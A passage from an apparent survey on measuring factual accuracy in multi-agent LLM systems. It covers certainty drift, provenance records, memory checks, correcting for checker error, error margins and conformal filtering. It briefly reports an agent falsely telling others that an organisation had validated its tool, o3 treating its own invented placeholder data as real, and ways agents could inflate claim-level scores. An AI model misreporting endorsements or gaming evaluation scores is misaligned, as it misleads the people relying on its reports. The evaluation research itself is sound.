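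The measure of whether the record itself stayed intact also needs careful interpretation, because it checks each stage separately. An output passes if it is valid JSON with the correct path and the same status, source and evidence that the agent received. In the single-model chains, between 84% and 94% of outputs passed at each stage. If failures were independent, only about 60% of chains would pass at all five stages (0.905 × 0.843 × 0.919 × 0.936 × 0.915). The real figure is probably higher, since failures tend to cluster in particular models. In the mixed chain, 64.6% of Mistral's outputs passed, followed by 99.9% of the last model's. The last model could not have repaired the records that Mistral damaged, because it was only returning what it had received.

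A preserved claim also may not be true. Every claim in the experiment was unsupported from the start, so a perfect score means the chain passed on an unsupported claim unchanged. The record would help if the final reader saw the label "unsupported" and discounted the claim, but the experiment had no such reader.

### When a hallucination score and accuracy both fall

Jamshidi and colleagues had two or three agents answer questions on ten topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each later agent read the question and all earlier answers, then wrote an updated answer. Across 250 chains of three agents, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 to 0.272. But factual accuracy, which they measured as agreement with verified reference facts, also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. They conclude that repeated refinement removes errors but also loses some correct detail.

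Their claim-level results make this plausible. They compared each claim with its next version and found that agents corrected 35.2% of the claims, weakened 19.4%, preserved 21.3% as hallucinations, made 7.3% worse and deleted 11.4%. In a further 3.8%, an agent damaged or removed something correct. Deleting a false claim lowers the hallucination score just as correcting it does, but the reader learns less.

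However, differences between the models could also explain the fall from 0.422 to 0.272. The average score for all of Llama 3 70B's answers was 0.272413, which matches the average for the last agent in the three-agent chains to six decimal places. GPT-5.3's average likewise equals the average for first agents. The main experiment therefore appears to have always put GPT-5.3 first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama last, so the first and last agents' scores come from different models as well as different positions.

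A smaller test that ran the models in other orders helps separate the two effects. When GPT-5.3 went last, its hallucination score was 0.326 or 0.338, depending on the order of the other two models, compared with 0.418 when it went first. Its accuracy barely changed, at 0.789 or 0.791 compared with 0.792. Reading earlier answers seems to lower the hallucination score, but by about half as much as in the headline result. Most of the apparent trade-off may come from switching to Llama.

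The score itself is also hard to interpret, because the paper defines it in two ways. The first definition, in its Equation 10, compares a claim with a list of reference facts. It takes the cosine similarity between the claim's embedding and each fact's embedding, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. If no fact is similar enough, the claim scores 1. Otherwise, the cosines become a probability distribution $P$ over the facts:

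$$P(g) = \frac{e^{\cos(c,g)}}{\sum_{g'} e^{\cos(c,g')}}$$

The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between $P$ and a distribution $Q$ that puts all its weight on the closest fact. With $M$ as the average of $P$ and $Q$, and $D$ as the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another), the score is

$$h(c) = \tfrac{1}{2} D(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(Q \,\|\, M)$$

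A claim that repeats a reference fact word for word should score 0. Suppose there are ten reference facts, the claim is identical to one of them (cosine 1) and the other nine are unrelated to it (cosine 0). The matching fact gets a probability of $e/(e+9) = 0.232$, and each of the others gets 0.085. In $M$, the matching fact has a weight of 0.616 and each of the others 0.043. Then

$$D(P \,\|\, M) = 0.232 \ln\frac{0.232}{0.616} + 0.768 \ln 2 = 0.306$$

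$$D(Q \,\|\, M) = \ln\frac{1}{0.616} = 0.485$$

and the score is the average of the two, or about 0.40. A claim whose closest fact has a cosine of only 0.7 would score 0.44, so the measure barely distinguishes a perfect match from a loose one. The score of a perfect match also rises with the length of the list, to 0.63 with 100 facts. The cause is that cosines cover too small a range for $P$ to concentrate on one fact. Dividing them by a small number such as 0.05 before taking exponentials would bring the score for the identical claim close to 0.

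The published results use the second definition, a fused score that combines a rule-based part with an LLM judge:

$$H = w\,H_{\text{rule}} + (1-w)\,H_{\text{LLM}}$$

For each claim, the rule-based part is

$$r = \frac{(1-s) + \lambda\psi}{1+\lambda}$$

where $s$ is the cosine with the closest reference fact, $\psi$ measures resemblance to known patterns of hallucination, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of those patterns. This part behaves better, because $1-s$ is 0 for an identical claim. But $\psi$ is never 0. For a claim unrelated to every known pattern it is 0.5, so with $\lambda = 1$ a perfect claim still scores 0.25. The judge sorts each claim into one of five categories, such as "factually correct" or "fabricated fact", and the resulting probabilities give a second score between 0 and 1. The weight $w$ rises when the claims lie close to the reference facts.

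The rule-based part can't reliably detect a wrong detail. "The bridge opened in 1947" is probably almost as close to the correct reference fact as "the bridge opened in 1974", so only the judge is likely to notice the error. A vague claim may also lie closer to the reference facts than a specific one, which would let an agent lower its score by writing less precisely. Before using a score like this, an evaluator should compute it for claims known to be true.

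### Claims that become more certain

The analyst's error in the Aldermere chain is common. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often models change the certainty of a sentence when they rewrite it. In one example, a radiology report gave a lung disease as a possible explanation for an X-ray finding, and the model's paraphrase presented it as the explanation.

Five models rewrote 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. GPT-5.4-mini then judged whether each rewrite or its original expressed more certainty, without knowing which was which. It made each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time, and contradictory results counted as ties. Human annotators agreed only weakly with each other on this task (Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement). The judge's ratings correlated with the average human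 rating at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical annotator. The judge's ratings are good enough for comparing large groups of sentences but not for judging a single claim.

Even when models only had to paraphrase a scientific finding, they changed its certainty in 38% to 64% of cases, compared with 24% to 38% for radiology sentences. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, although Llama 3.3 70B lowered it more often in the medical texts. The problem persisted in larger models. When rewriting findings as news, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the certainty of 75% of the findings and Claude Opus 4.7 changed it in 56%.

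Repeated rewriting matters most for a chain of agents, and it affected the two kinds of text differently. Nearly all of the change in scientific findings came in the first rewrite, while radiology sentences kept becoming more certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. These sentences contained about three times as many words such as "may" and "suggests", which left more for later rewrites to remove, but Belem and colleagues did not establish that this was the cause.

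Telling models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty reduced changes in scientific paraphrases only from 51% to 40%. The instruction about certainty made increases and decreases about equally common, so average certainty was roughly right. An evaluator who checked only the average would miss that two in five sentences were still wrong.

Two-way entailment should label a dropped "may" as an expansion. But with a threshold as low as 0.30, an entailment model may well classify "repairs may cost £4 million" as entailing "repairs will cost £4 million", so the claims would be labelled "equivalent". Separately comparing the certainty of claims labelled equivalent would probably catch some of these cases. No study has tested the two checks together on agents' messages.

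### Instructions and message formats

Estimates of how quickly claims deteriorate vary widely, largely because the experiments give agents different tasks. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had models with 7 to 9 billion parameters translate English texts into other languages and back, up to 100 times, and scored each version against the original with FActScore. With French as the only other language, the score fell slowly. When each round went through French, Thai, Chinese and German, with two models taking turns at random, the score fell to 0.05 by the tenth round. In one chain through Thai, a news story about a lorry driver's fine became a story about a small car that received compensation.

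Stricter prompts preserved more facts, as did a lower temperature, which makes a model's choice of words less random. But Belem and colleagues found that removing the randomness entirely made models change the certainty of claims more often, mostly by increasing it. Lowering the temperature may therefore protect names and numbers but not hedges.

Strong models told to pass on everything lose almost no facts. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) gave agents short briefs containing twelve invented facts, such as the owner of a ticket or a deadline in days. Each agent had to write out the complete brief again for the next, in one of five formats. After a brief had passed through six agents running DeepSeek-V4-flash, a grader could still answer at least 97.3% of questions about the facts in every format. Asking each agent to analyse the brief before passing it on made the messages longer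 but changed the share of questions answered by less than two percentage points.

With a model of only 1.5 billion parameters, the format strongly affected how many facts survived. Ordinary prose with an instruction to keep names and numbers exact preserved 96% of the facts at the first step and 82% after six. JSON with fixed fields preserved 80% at the first step and lost 5 points over the next five, while free prose without the extra instruction lost 22. Converting a brief into JSON was hard for the weak model, but later agents could copy the fields.

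This supports the suspicion that the JSON format explains part of Cao and Dou's result. It also suggests another remedy, which is to use prose with the instruction to be exact. With the strong model, this preserved every fact and used 26% fewer tokens than JSON.

A format that preserves true claims can also preserve false ones. In another experiment with the weak model, Zeng changed the name of one owner after the third agent. The wrong name was still there after the sixth agent in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format. The other eleven facts showed no detectable damage. The test is narrow because nothing else in the brief could reveal that the name was wrong. An error that conflicts with another fact might be easier to correct but might also do more harm.

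When agents in an experiment pass on a message faithfully, much of that fidelity can come from an instruction to be accurate. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of studies that simulate societies with LLMs, repeats an earlier experiment in which 15 agents were prompted to pass a message down a line "as accurately as possible". Without those words, the message drifted significantly faster. The drift was not statistically distinguishable from that of agents told to be inaccurate, though with so few messages this does not prove that the two were equal. Agents in real systems usually have to select and summarise, so near-perfect results from copying tasks probably overstate how accurately they pass on claims. An evaluator should measure drift with the prompts the system uses.

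### Checking a claim before it enters memory

False claims can spread through an agent's own memory as well as from one agent to another. Tekofsky says that OpenAI's o3 tends to invent placeholder data, such as an account name, when it gets stuck. She suspects that when the agent later condenses its memory, it drops the note saying the data is invented and then treats the placeholder as real.

*ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) checks each claim before an agent stores it. An LLM gives the claim five ratings, from 0 to 1, for how strongly the context supports it, and the agent stores the claim only if the ratings average at least 0.7. Zhang and Li tested this with equal numbers of true and false claims, so if an agent stored every claim, 50% of its memory would be false. The last two columns below are calculated from the published rates and the number of claims in each test.

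| Test | False claims in memory | True claims stored | False claims stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented texts | 1.2% | 1,000 of 1,000 | About 12 of 1,000 |
| Long conversations | 34.1% | 29 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Shorter conversations about people's lives | 36.7% | 38 of 41 | 22 of 41 |

The first result is close to perfect because the texts were short and unambiguous, and Zhang and Li treat it as an upper limit. In the long conversations, the check rejected 70% of the false claims but also 42% of the true ones. In the shorter conversations, it accepted more than half of the false claims. These tests were easier than real use because the researchers had already put the correct version of each claim into the agent's memory, where the check could find it.

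The check tests whether the context supports a claim, so its result depends on which context it uses. When Sonnet 4.5 told the group that Heifer had validated the tool, that message fully supported the claim "Heifer validated our tool". A check against the message alone would have let Opus 4.1 store the claim, while a check against Heifer's email would probably have rejected it. For claims that come from another agent, the check should use the original document or, if the claim is about that agent's own work, the agent's log.

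### Keeping the original with the claim

Sending the original passage along with a claim, or instead of it, avoids much of the drift. In *Neuro-Inspired Inhibitory Message Passing for Accurate and Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Siboni, Springer and Rostami (2026) gave all the agents in a group some shared evidence that pointed to a wrong answer or to none, and spread the decisive sentences among individual agents. Agents normally read each other's messages in full. In their system, a program matches rare words, without calling a model, to detect when a message restates a sentence from its sender's evidence. It then forwards only the original sentence, once, to agents that lack it. Average accuracy rose by 39 to 77 percentage points across three sets of tasks.

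Several things changed at once in that comparison, but a further test isolates the effect of the wording. Accuracy fell by 35 to 51 points when the program forwarded the sender's own restatement of the same evidence, and by 23 to 58 points when it forwarded claims that an LLM had extracted from the messages. A neutral paraphrase of the original sentence did almost as well as the original, so rewriting alone was not the problem. In most cases, the sender was arguing for a wrong answer when it restated the evidence, and its restatement often included part of that argument.

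The tasks suited this method because the right answer always followed from combining the original sentences. The program also does not check whether a sentence is true. When Siboni and colleagues planted a false sentence, accuracy fell, and the program could not withdraw that sentence.

A provenance record for agents' claims should therefore contain the original passage itself, and software should carry it. Cao and Dou's agents had to copy the source and evidence into every reply, which gave them a chance to damage a record that a program could have passed on unchanged. For the Aldermere repair cost, the record might look like this:

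| Step | Wording | Compared with the source | Compared with the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source document | "Repairs may cost up to £4 million" | | |
| Search agent | "Repairs may cost up to £4 million" | Equivalent | Equivalent |
| Analyst | "Repairs will cost £4 million" | Expanded | Expanded |
| Writer | "Repairs will cost £4 million" | Expanded | Equivalent |

Each row should also link to the stored message, so a person can overrule a wrong label. If the source document turns out to be wrong, the same links show which agents repeated the claim and who received it. In the AI Village, a person with a record like this could have started from Heifer's refusal and found every email that reported an endorsement.

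## Turning verdicts into a score with an error margin

The same verdicts can produce very different scores, depending on which claims are counted. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had professional annotators check 1,913 claims that older LLMs had made when answering questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. The evidence supported 929 claims, refuted 250 and did not settle 559. The other 175 were opinions or statements that nobody could judge. The supported claims are 49% of the whole list, 53% of those that can be judged, and 79% of those that the evidence settled.

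### Unsettled claims and refusals

Counting unverifiable claims as unsupported penalises an agent for true but obscure claims, but leaving them out rewards it for writing things that nobody can check. An evaluator should therefore publish the supported, contradicted and unverifiable shares separately, and state which claims the main score includes.

Refusals cause a similar problem. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, re-tested five training methods intended to make models more accurate. On a set of 500 short questions, one published model's accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 2.0% to 5.7%. But the share of questions it declined rose from 10% to 93%, so the number of correct answers fell from 9 to about 2.

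Evaluators also need a rule for scoring answers that contain no claims. Another of the five methods produced a model that usually replied in about one word, and most of its replies to general questions contained no claims. Its average precision was 10% when such replies scored zero and 78% when Amatya and colleagues left them out. The equivalent for agents is a subagent's report of "I found nothing", which an evaluator should count separately.

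### Weighting claims and averaging reports

An unweighted score hardly changes when the most important claim is wrong. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) had an LLM falsify the key fact in answers to 6,733 questions, for instance by calling Geronimo a leader of the Sioux instead of the Apache. For questions with a single right answer, the average FActScore fell only from 83% to 77%. When an LLM first picked out the claims vital to the question, precision on those claims alone fell from 73% to 49%. For open questions, such as requests for biographies, precision on vital claims fell only from 83% to 75%, partly because it is unclear which facts in a biography matter most.

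Instead of dropping minor claims, an evaluator can give each claim $i$ a weight $w_i$. With $s_i$ equal to 1 for a supported claim and 0 for any other, the weighted precision is

$$P_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

If the opening year of the Aldermere bridge has a weight of 1, the repair cost a weight of 2 and the safety finding a weight of 3, the writer scores 1/6, or 17%, instead of the unweighted 33%. Wanner and colleagues don't specify where the weights should come from, while Ning and colleagues derive them from how many strong models mention a claim. An evaluator should choose the weights before seeing any verdicts and publish the unweighted score too.

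Weighting also makes the score depend more on claims that checkers find difficult. All six models that Niwa and colleagues tested were 4 to 12 percentage points less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones. The difference was statistically clear for three of them.

When reports differ in length, the score depends on whether their claims are pooled or their individual scores are averaged. If one report has 2 supported claims out of 2 and another has 10 out of 20, pooling gives 12 of 22, or 55%, while averaging gives 75%. The pooled figure suits a reader who will take single claims from many reports, and the average suits someone who will rely on one whole report. In biographies by the untrained model that Amatya and colleagues used for comparison, an average of 12.0 of 27.6 claims were supported, which is 43% when pooled, but the average precision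 per biography was 35%. In a multi-agent system, pooling also lets the agent that writes the most dominate the score.

### Precision, recall and F1@K

If a text has $T$ claims and the reference supports $S$ of them, its precision is $P = S/T$. Recall is the share of the facts a text should contain that actually appear in it, so measuring it properly requires a list of those facts. *Beyond Precision* describes one way to make the list, in which an LLM rates candidate facts from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for importance to the topic, and the facts with the highest combined ratings are kept.

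SAFE's designers avoided the list by assuming that $K$ supported claims are enough for full recall. Their score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision and this simplified recall:

$$R_K = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right) \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2 P R_K}{P + R_K}$$

F1@K is 0 if no claim is supported. With 18 of 20 claims supported and $K = 30$, precision is 0.9 and recall is 0.6, so F1@K is 1.08/1.5, or 0.72.

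The choice of $K$ is a value judgement about how much a reader wants to know, and it can change which of two reports scores higher. The table compares that report with a longer, less precise one.

| | K = 18 | K = 30 | K = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 claims supported | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| 30 of 40 claims supported | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.60 |

The right $K$ depends on what the reader needs, so measurement can't determine it. A lead agent that needs a quick answer from a subagent may want five facts, while an engineer planning repairs may want sixty. $R_K$ also counts any supported claim, however minor, so a report on the Aldermere bridge could reach full recall without mentioning the corrosion.

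Evaluators often set $K$ to the median number of claims in the answers they are comparing, so a model's score depends on which other models are in the comparison. The same biographies from the untrained model scored 0.44 at $K = 5$ and 0.33 at $K = 29$. Amatya and colleagues obtained these two values of $K$ from different groups of models. When they added one more model to a group, $K$ rose from 20 to 23, and the only statistically significant improvement in F1@K disappeared. An evaluator should fix $K$ in advance based on what the reader needs, and report precision and the number of supported claims alongside the score.

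### Testing the checker

To estimate how often a checker is wrong, an evaluator has people label a random sample of claims without seeing the checker's verdicts, which could sway them. Comparing the labels with the verdicts gives the checker's sensitivity, the share of supported claims it passes, and its specificity, the share of unsupported claims it rejects.

Amatya and colleagues tested VeriScore's checker in a similar way, by having two team members label the same 300 claims. The two agreed on 78% of the claims, and the checker agreed with their consensus on 84%. Where the two people agreed, 97% of the checker's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. The checker was too strict, so the models' real precision is probably higher than their scores.

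A random sample from a reliable system may contain too few false claims to measure specificity, but the evaluator can add some by planting errors. The evaluator alters correct claims, for example by changing "two of six piers" to "three of six piers", and counts how often the checker rejects the altered versions. This needs little expertise because the evaluator knows what changed. But the result applies only to the kinds of error planted, and invented errors may be easier to spot than real ones. The planted errors should therefore include ones the agents are known to make, such as dropping "may" or "up to".

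A second judge from another model family can show how much a result depends on the first. When Amatya and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with gpt-oss-120b as the judge of short answers, up to a third of the verdicts on one test changed. The untrained model's accuracy rose from 42% to 47%, but the two models with the largest losses still did far worse than the rest. Comparisons between systems may therefore be more stable than absolute scores. Both judges come from OpenAI, so switching to another company's model might have changed more verdicts.

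Claims on which two judges disagree are good candidates for human review, but the sample must also include claims on which they agree. Otherwise, the estimates of sensitivity and specificity will be misleading.

### Errors in the human labels

Human labels are expensive and often wrong. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim for three professional annotators, so labelling 200 claims at that price would cost about $1,500.

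Even experts can mislabel claims in their own fields. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from research agents' reports on topics in the specialists' fields. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and four in five of these tests were planted errors. Working alone, the specialists labelled 60.8% of the hidden tests correctly, so they labelled at most about three quarters of the planted errors correctly.

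The specialists did much better when reviewing disputes. In each round, an AI agent checked the claims and submitted evidence wherever it disagreed with the current label, and a specialist decided which side had the better case. After four rounds, accuracy on the hidden tests was 90.9%. This is a good way to improve labels, but labels that people revised after reading a checker's arguments are no longer independent of that checker. To measure the checker's error rates, an evaluator should record blind labels before having people review the disagreements.

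Published test sets have the same problem. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for bad labels in 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. Four LLMs judged every example, and three LLM judges reviewed the reasoning wherever a model disagreed with the published label. People then inspected the 344 examples where that reasoning passed all three reviews. They found that 117 of the 1,749 labels (6.7%) were wrong and another 159 examples (9.1%) were ambiguous, for instance because the document gave only part of a person's name. More labels are probably wrong, since nobody inspected the examples on which the LLMs agreed with the published label.

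Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed the ranking of checkers. MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth of nine, behind three larger models it had beaten before. The cleaning may have favoured large models slightly, because people saw only labels that other large models had disputed. Seo and colleagues left the four models used to find those labels out of the ranking, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

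Annotation errors can be much more common in technical material. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports errors in about 42% of the examples examined from two datasets for translating English into formal logic. Correcting these errors raised the measured accuracy of leading LLMs by 11 to 23 percentage points. Formal logic is harder to annotate than most claims in agents' messages, so the 42% rate is probably close to a worst case.

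### Correcting for the checker's mistakes

If an evaluator knows the checker's error rates, a short calculation removes their effect on the total. Let $\theta$ be the true share of supported claims, $q_1$ the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity. The checker passes $q_1$ of the supported claims and, by mistake, $1 - q_0$ of the unsupported ones. The share it passes overall is therefore

$$p = q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta)$$

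Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose the checker marks 85% of claims as supported, passes 95% of supported claims and rejects 80% of unsupported ones. Then

$$\theta = \frac{0.85 + 0.80 - 1}{0.80 + 0.95 - 1} = \frac{0.65}{0.75} \approx 0.867$$

or 86.7%. Out of 100 claims, about 87 are supported and the checker passes 82 of them. It also passes 3 of the 13 unsupported claims, which makes 85. Of the 15 claims it rejects, about 4 are supported, but the calculation can't identify which ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation. The formula is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen.

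The correction fails when the checker is little better than guessing, because the denominator is then close to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) discusses this problem. If sensitivity is 55% and specificity 50%, the denominator is 0.05, and a change of one percentage point in the share of passed claims moves the estimate by 20 points. The correction can also give an impossible estimate. If the checker in the example had passed only 15% of claims, fewer than the 20% it would pass if every claim were unsupported, the result would be −6.7%. This can happen by chance in a small sample, or because the checker's measured error rates do not apply to these claims.

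Error rates measured on one system may not hold for another. If the checker rejects only 60% of a new system's unsupported claims, the same 85% implies a true share of 81.8%. Agents' messages mix claims about the world, documents and the agents' own work, and a checker is unlikely to judge all of them equally well. The evaluator should estimate the error rates separately for each kind if the sample is large enough.

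The error rates and the score must also refer to the same unit. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of a judge that missed most problems in agents handling real transactions, measured the judge's recall for each failure pattern, but the formula requires recall for each conversation turn. The study therefore presents its corrected figures only as an illustration. It also warns that the true error rate could still be high when a judge with such low recall flags almost nothing.

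A different method avoids the division. The evaluator has people label a random sample of the system's own claims, then adjusts the human result by the difference between the checker's rate on all claims and its rate on the sample:

$$\theta = \text{human rate on sample} + \lambda\,(\text{checker's rate on all claims} - \text{checker's rate on sample})$$

If people find 84% of the sampled claims supported, and the checker passes 82% of the sample and 85% of all claims, the estimate with $\lambda = 1$ is 87%. The method, called PPI++, chooses $\lambda$ to minimize the error margin. If the checker is useless, $\lambda$ is close to 0 and the estimate is essentially the human result. This makes PPI++ safer than the Rogan–Gladen formula when the checker is weak, but it requires new human labels for every system.

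The calculation also depends on how the evaluator drew the sample. Amatya and colleagues balanced theirs between accepted and rejected claims, so it directly shows how often each verdict is right, but not the checker's sensitivity or specificity. With a sample like this, the evaluator can estimate the true share of supported claims by adding those in the accepted and rejected groups. If the checker accepts 40% of a system's claims, and 97% of the accepted and 35% of the rejected claims are supported, the true share is 0.4 × 0.97 + 0.6 × 0.35, or about 60%. Amatya and colleagues' rates come only from claims on which both people agreed, so they may not apply to harder ones.

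### The error margin

Suppose the 85% comes from 200 claims, ten from each of 20 reports. If the claims were independent, the standard error would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{200}} = 0.025$$

or 2.5 percentage points. But claims in one report often share a source, so one bad source can make several of them wrong. If $m$ is the number of claims per report and $\rho$ the correlation between verdicts in the same report, the standard error grows by a factor of

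$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With $m = 10$ and $\rho = 0.3$, the factor is $\sqrt{3.7}$, or 1.92, and the standard error is 4.9 points. The 200 claims provide as much information as about 54 independent ones, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 75% to 95%.

Checking more claims in the same reports barely helps. Even with unlimited claims per report, the standard error would be 4.4 points. Spreading the same number of checks as before across 40 reports, with five claims in each, lowers the standard error to 3.7 points.

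Correcting for the checker's mistakes widens the margin. The formula divides the sampling error by 0.75 as well, so the standard error of the 86.7% is 6.5 points. If the evaluator estimated the checker's error rates from 170 supported and 30 unsupported claims, the uncertainty in those rates would raise the standard error to about 6.9 points.

These formulas also assume that the errors are roughly normally distributed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against that assumption with fewer than a few hundred data points, and here the evaluator has only 20 independent reports. If all 200 claims pass, for example, the formula wrongly gives a standard error of zero.

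### Why whole runs are the unit

When agents share messages, reports from the same run are not independent either. The Aldermere writer's cost claim is wrong because the analyst's claim was wrong, so counting their reports as separate evidence would make the error margin too small. If the 20 reports came from five runs of four agents, and the correlation of 0.3 held across each whole run, the standard error before correction would be 9.0 points instead of 4.9.

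The bootstrap, which estimates a margin by repeatedly resampling the data, can take this into account. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a version that also includes checker error. The study compares reviews of 82 scientific papers, and its bootstrap resamples whole papers because reviews of the same paper are related. An evaluator of agents can follow the same steps with runs:

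1. Draw as many runs as the original data has, at random and with replacement, and keep every claim from each run drawn.
2. Calculate the share of claims that the checker passed.
3. Draw new values for the sensitivity and specificity, to reflect the limited number of human labels behind them.
4. Apply the Rogan–Gladen formula and store the result.

After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. With only five runs, this interval is unreliable, and the only real fix is to do more runs.

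If several runs use the same task, the evaluator should resample tasks rather than individual runs, because a hard task can cause errors in all of its runs. Runs in which agents share a memory also count as one unit. To compare two systems on the same tasks, the evaluator should use the same resampled tasks for both and calculate the difference in their scores for each resample, so that differences in task difficulty largely cancel out.

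### Conformal filtering

An evaluator can also use the verdicts to decide which claims to show a reader. Conformal filtering removes claims with low confidence scores so that, in a chosen share of answers such as 90%, every remaining claim is supported.

To set the cut-off, the evaluator collects $n$ calibration answers with a confidence score and a correct label for every claim. For each answer, the evaluator finds the highest score of any unsupported claim, then sorts these $n$ values from lowest to highest. The cut-off is the value in position

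$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where $\alpha$ is the accepted error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 30 answers and a target of 90%, $k$ is 28. The filter then removes every claim in a new answer that scores below the cut-off. If the new answer resembles the calibration answers, its own highest-scoring unsupported claim is equally likely to take any of the 31 positions among them. The chance that it falls in the first 28, where the filter removes it, is 28/31, or 90.3%.

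The guarantee assumes that the labels are right and that the new answers are exchangeable with the calibration answers, meaning that they come from the same kind of questions and the same system. It holds on average across answers, so the success rate may be lower for a particular topic. An answer also counts as a success if the filter has removed everything from it.

When a system searches in several steps, much of its apparent success comes from empty answers, which count as having no unsupported claims. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested two models on three sets of questions, with up to three searches per question and each new query based on earlier results. At a 95% target, between 95.8% and 97.2% of filtered answers contained no unsupported claim, up from 55.6% to 76.0% before filtering. But the filter kept only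 4% to 31% of the claims. In the worst case, GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, it removed every claim from about 90% of the answers, and only 72% of the remaining answers were fully supported.

A follow-up, *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026), lets the model decide whether to search again. The table shows the results for GPT-6 Luna.

| Questions | Target | Answers not emptied | Claims kept | Fully supported, among answers not emptied |
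|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | No filter | 100% | 100% | 81.4% |
| | 90% | 79.6% | 62.3% | 88.8% |
| | 95% | 36.5% | 23.6% | 95.2% |
| Natural Questions | No filter | 100% | 100% | 65.3% |
| | 90% | 51.4% | 36.0% | 84.5% |
| | 95% | 17.2% | 10.7% | 89.1% |
| TriviaQA | No filter | 100% | 100% | 85.3% |
| | 90% | 74.4% | 69.7% | 89.4% |
| | 95% | 51.2% | 43.2% | 95.6% |

The remaining answers were clearly more reliable, but going from 90% to 95% removed a large part of the content. Each row is based on only 60 questions, which Rehman and Yeh split 100 different ways into calibration and test halves. The same model wrote the answers and labelled the claims, so it may have accepted some of its own errors.

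The confidence score in both studies may explain part of the loss. It measures how similar a claim is to a retrieved passage and how similar that passage is to the search query, so the Aldermere writer's unsupported claim about the repair cost would get a high score. If such claims are common in the calibration answers, the cut-off has to be very high, and the filter also removes many correct claims.

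Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that small entailment models score claims at least as well as LLMs do, with less than a hundredth of the computation. They also tested the filter when the exchangeability assumption fails. When they calibrated it on claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to answers from a small Qwen model, the share of fully supported answers often fell below the target, most of all in mathematics. Replacing some true claims with plausible false ones also reduced that share sharply. Adding the same proportion of false claims to the calibration data restored the target rate but produced many more empty answers.

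Changing an agent's model, prompt or tools breaks the assumption, so the evaluator has to recalibrate the filter after each change. Answers from one run can share errors, so the calibration set should contain only one answer per run. A 95% target requires at least 19 answers. With fewer, $k$ is larger than $n$, so no calibration value can serve as the cut-off and the filter has to remove every claim.

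## What claim-level scores miss and how they can be inflated

A report can get a perfect score from an error-free checker and still mislead its reader. Claim-level scores usually ignore the order of events, how the text links them, and anything it leaves out. They also count a trivial claim the same as an important one, so an agent can raise its score by adding trivial claims.

### True claims that mislead together

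Suppose a longer version of the source document says that inspectors found corrosion in the Aldermere bridge in May, the council closed the bridge in June, and a lorry hit one of the piers in July. A writer agent reports the three events without dates and puts the collision first. Every claim is true, so factual precision is 100%, but readers will probably conclude that the collision led to the inspection and closure.

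*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) tests whether checkers detect this kind of deception. Its benchmark, MontageLie, starts from 1,303 summaries of television episodes and literary texts. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events, a program shuffled them, and GPT-4o-mini wrote a new account by adding one event at a time, as if each had followed the last. Each summary has four false versions, ranging from almost reversed to only slightly out of order. Annotators inspected 200 false accounts and found that nearly all kept the original's core events but changed its meaning.

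The checkers did badly. FActScore, running on GPT-4o-mini, had an AUROC of 50.5%, barely above chance. The same model reached 64.2% when it judged the whole text at once, and no other existing method the team tested beat that score.

Zheng and colleagues propose DoveScore, which adds a check on order. It separates claims about events from descriptive claims such as "the bridge has six piers", and checks both kinds against the source. It then compares the order of the supported events in the text with their order in the source. If $S_E$ and $S_D$ are the supported shares of the event claims and the descriptive claims, $S_O$ is the share of event pairs in the right order, and $\alpha$ is the share of all claims that describe events, the score is

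$$\alpha\, S_E\, S_O + (1-\alpha)\, S_D$$

In the lorry example, two of the three event pairs are in the wrong order, so $S_O$ is 1/3. With one true descriptive claim added, $\alpha$ is 3/4 and the score is 3/4 × 1 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 50%, instead of 100%.

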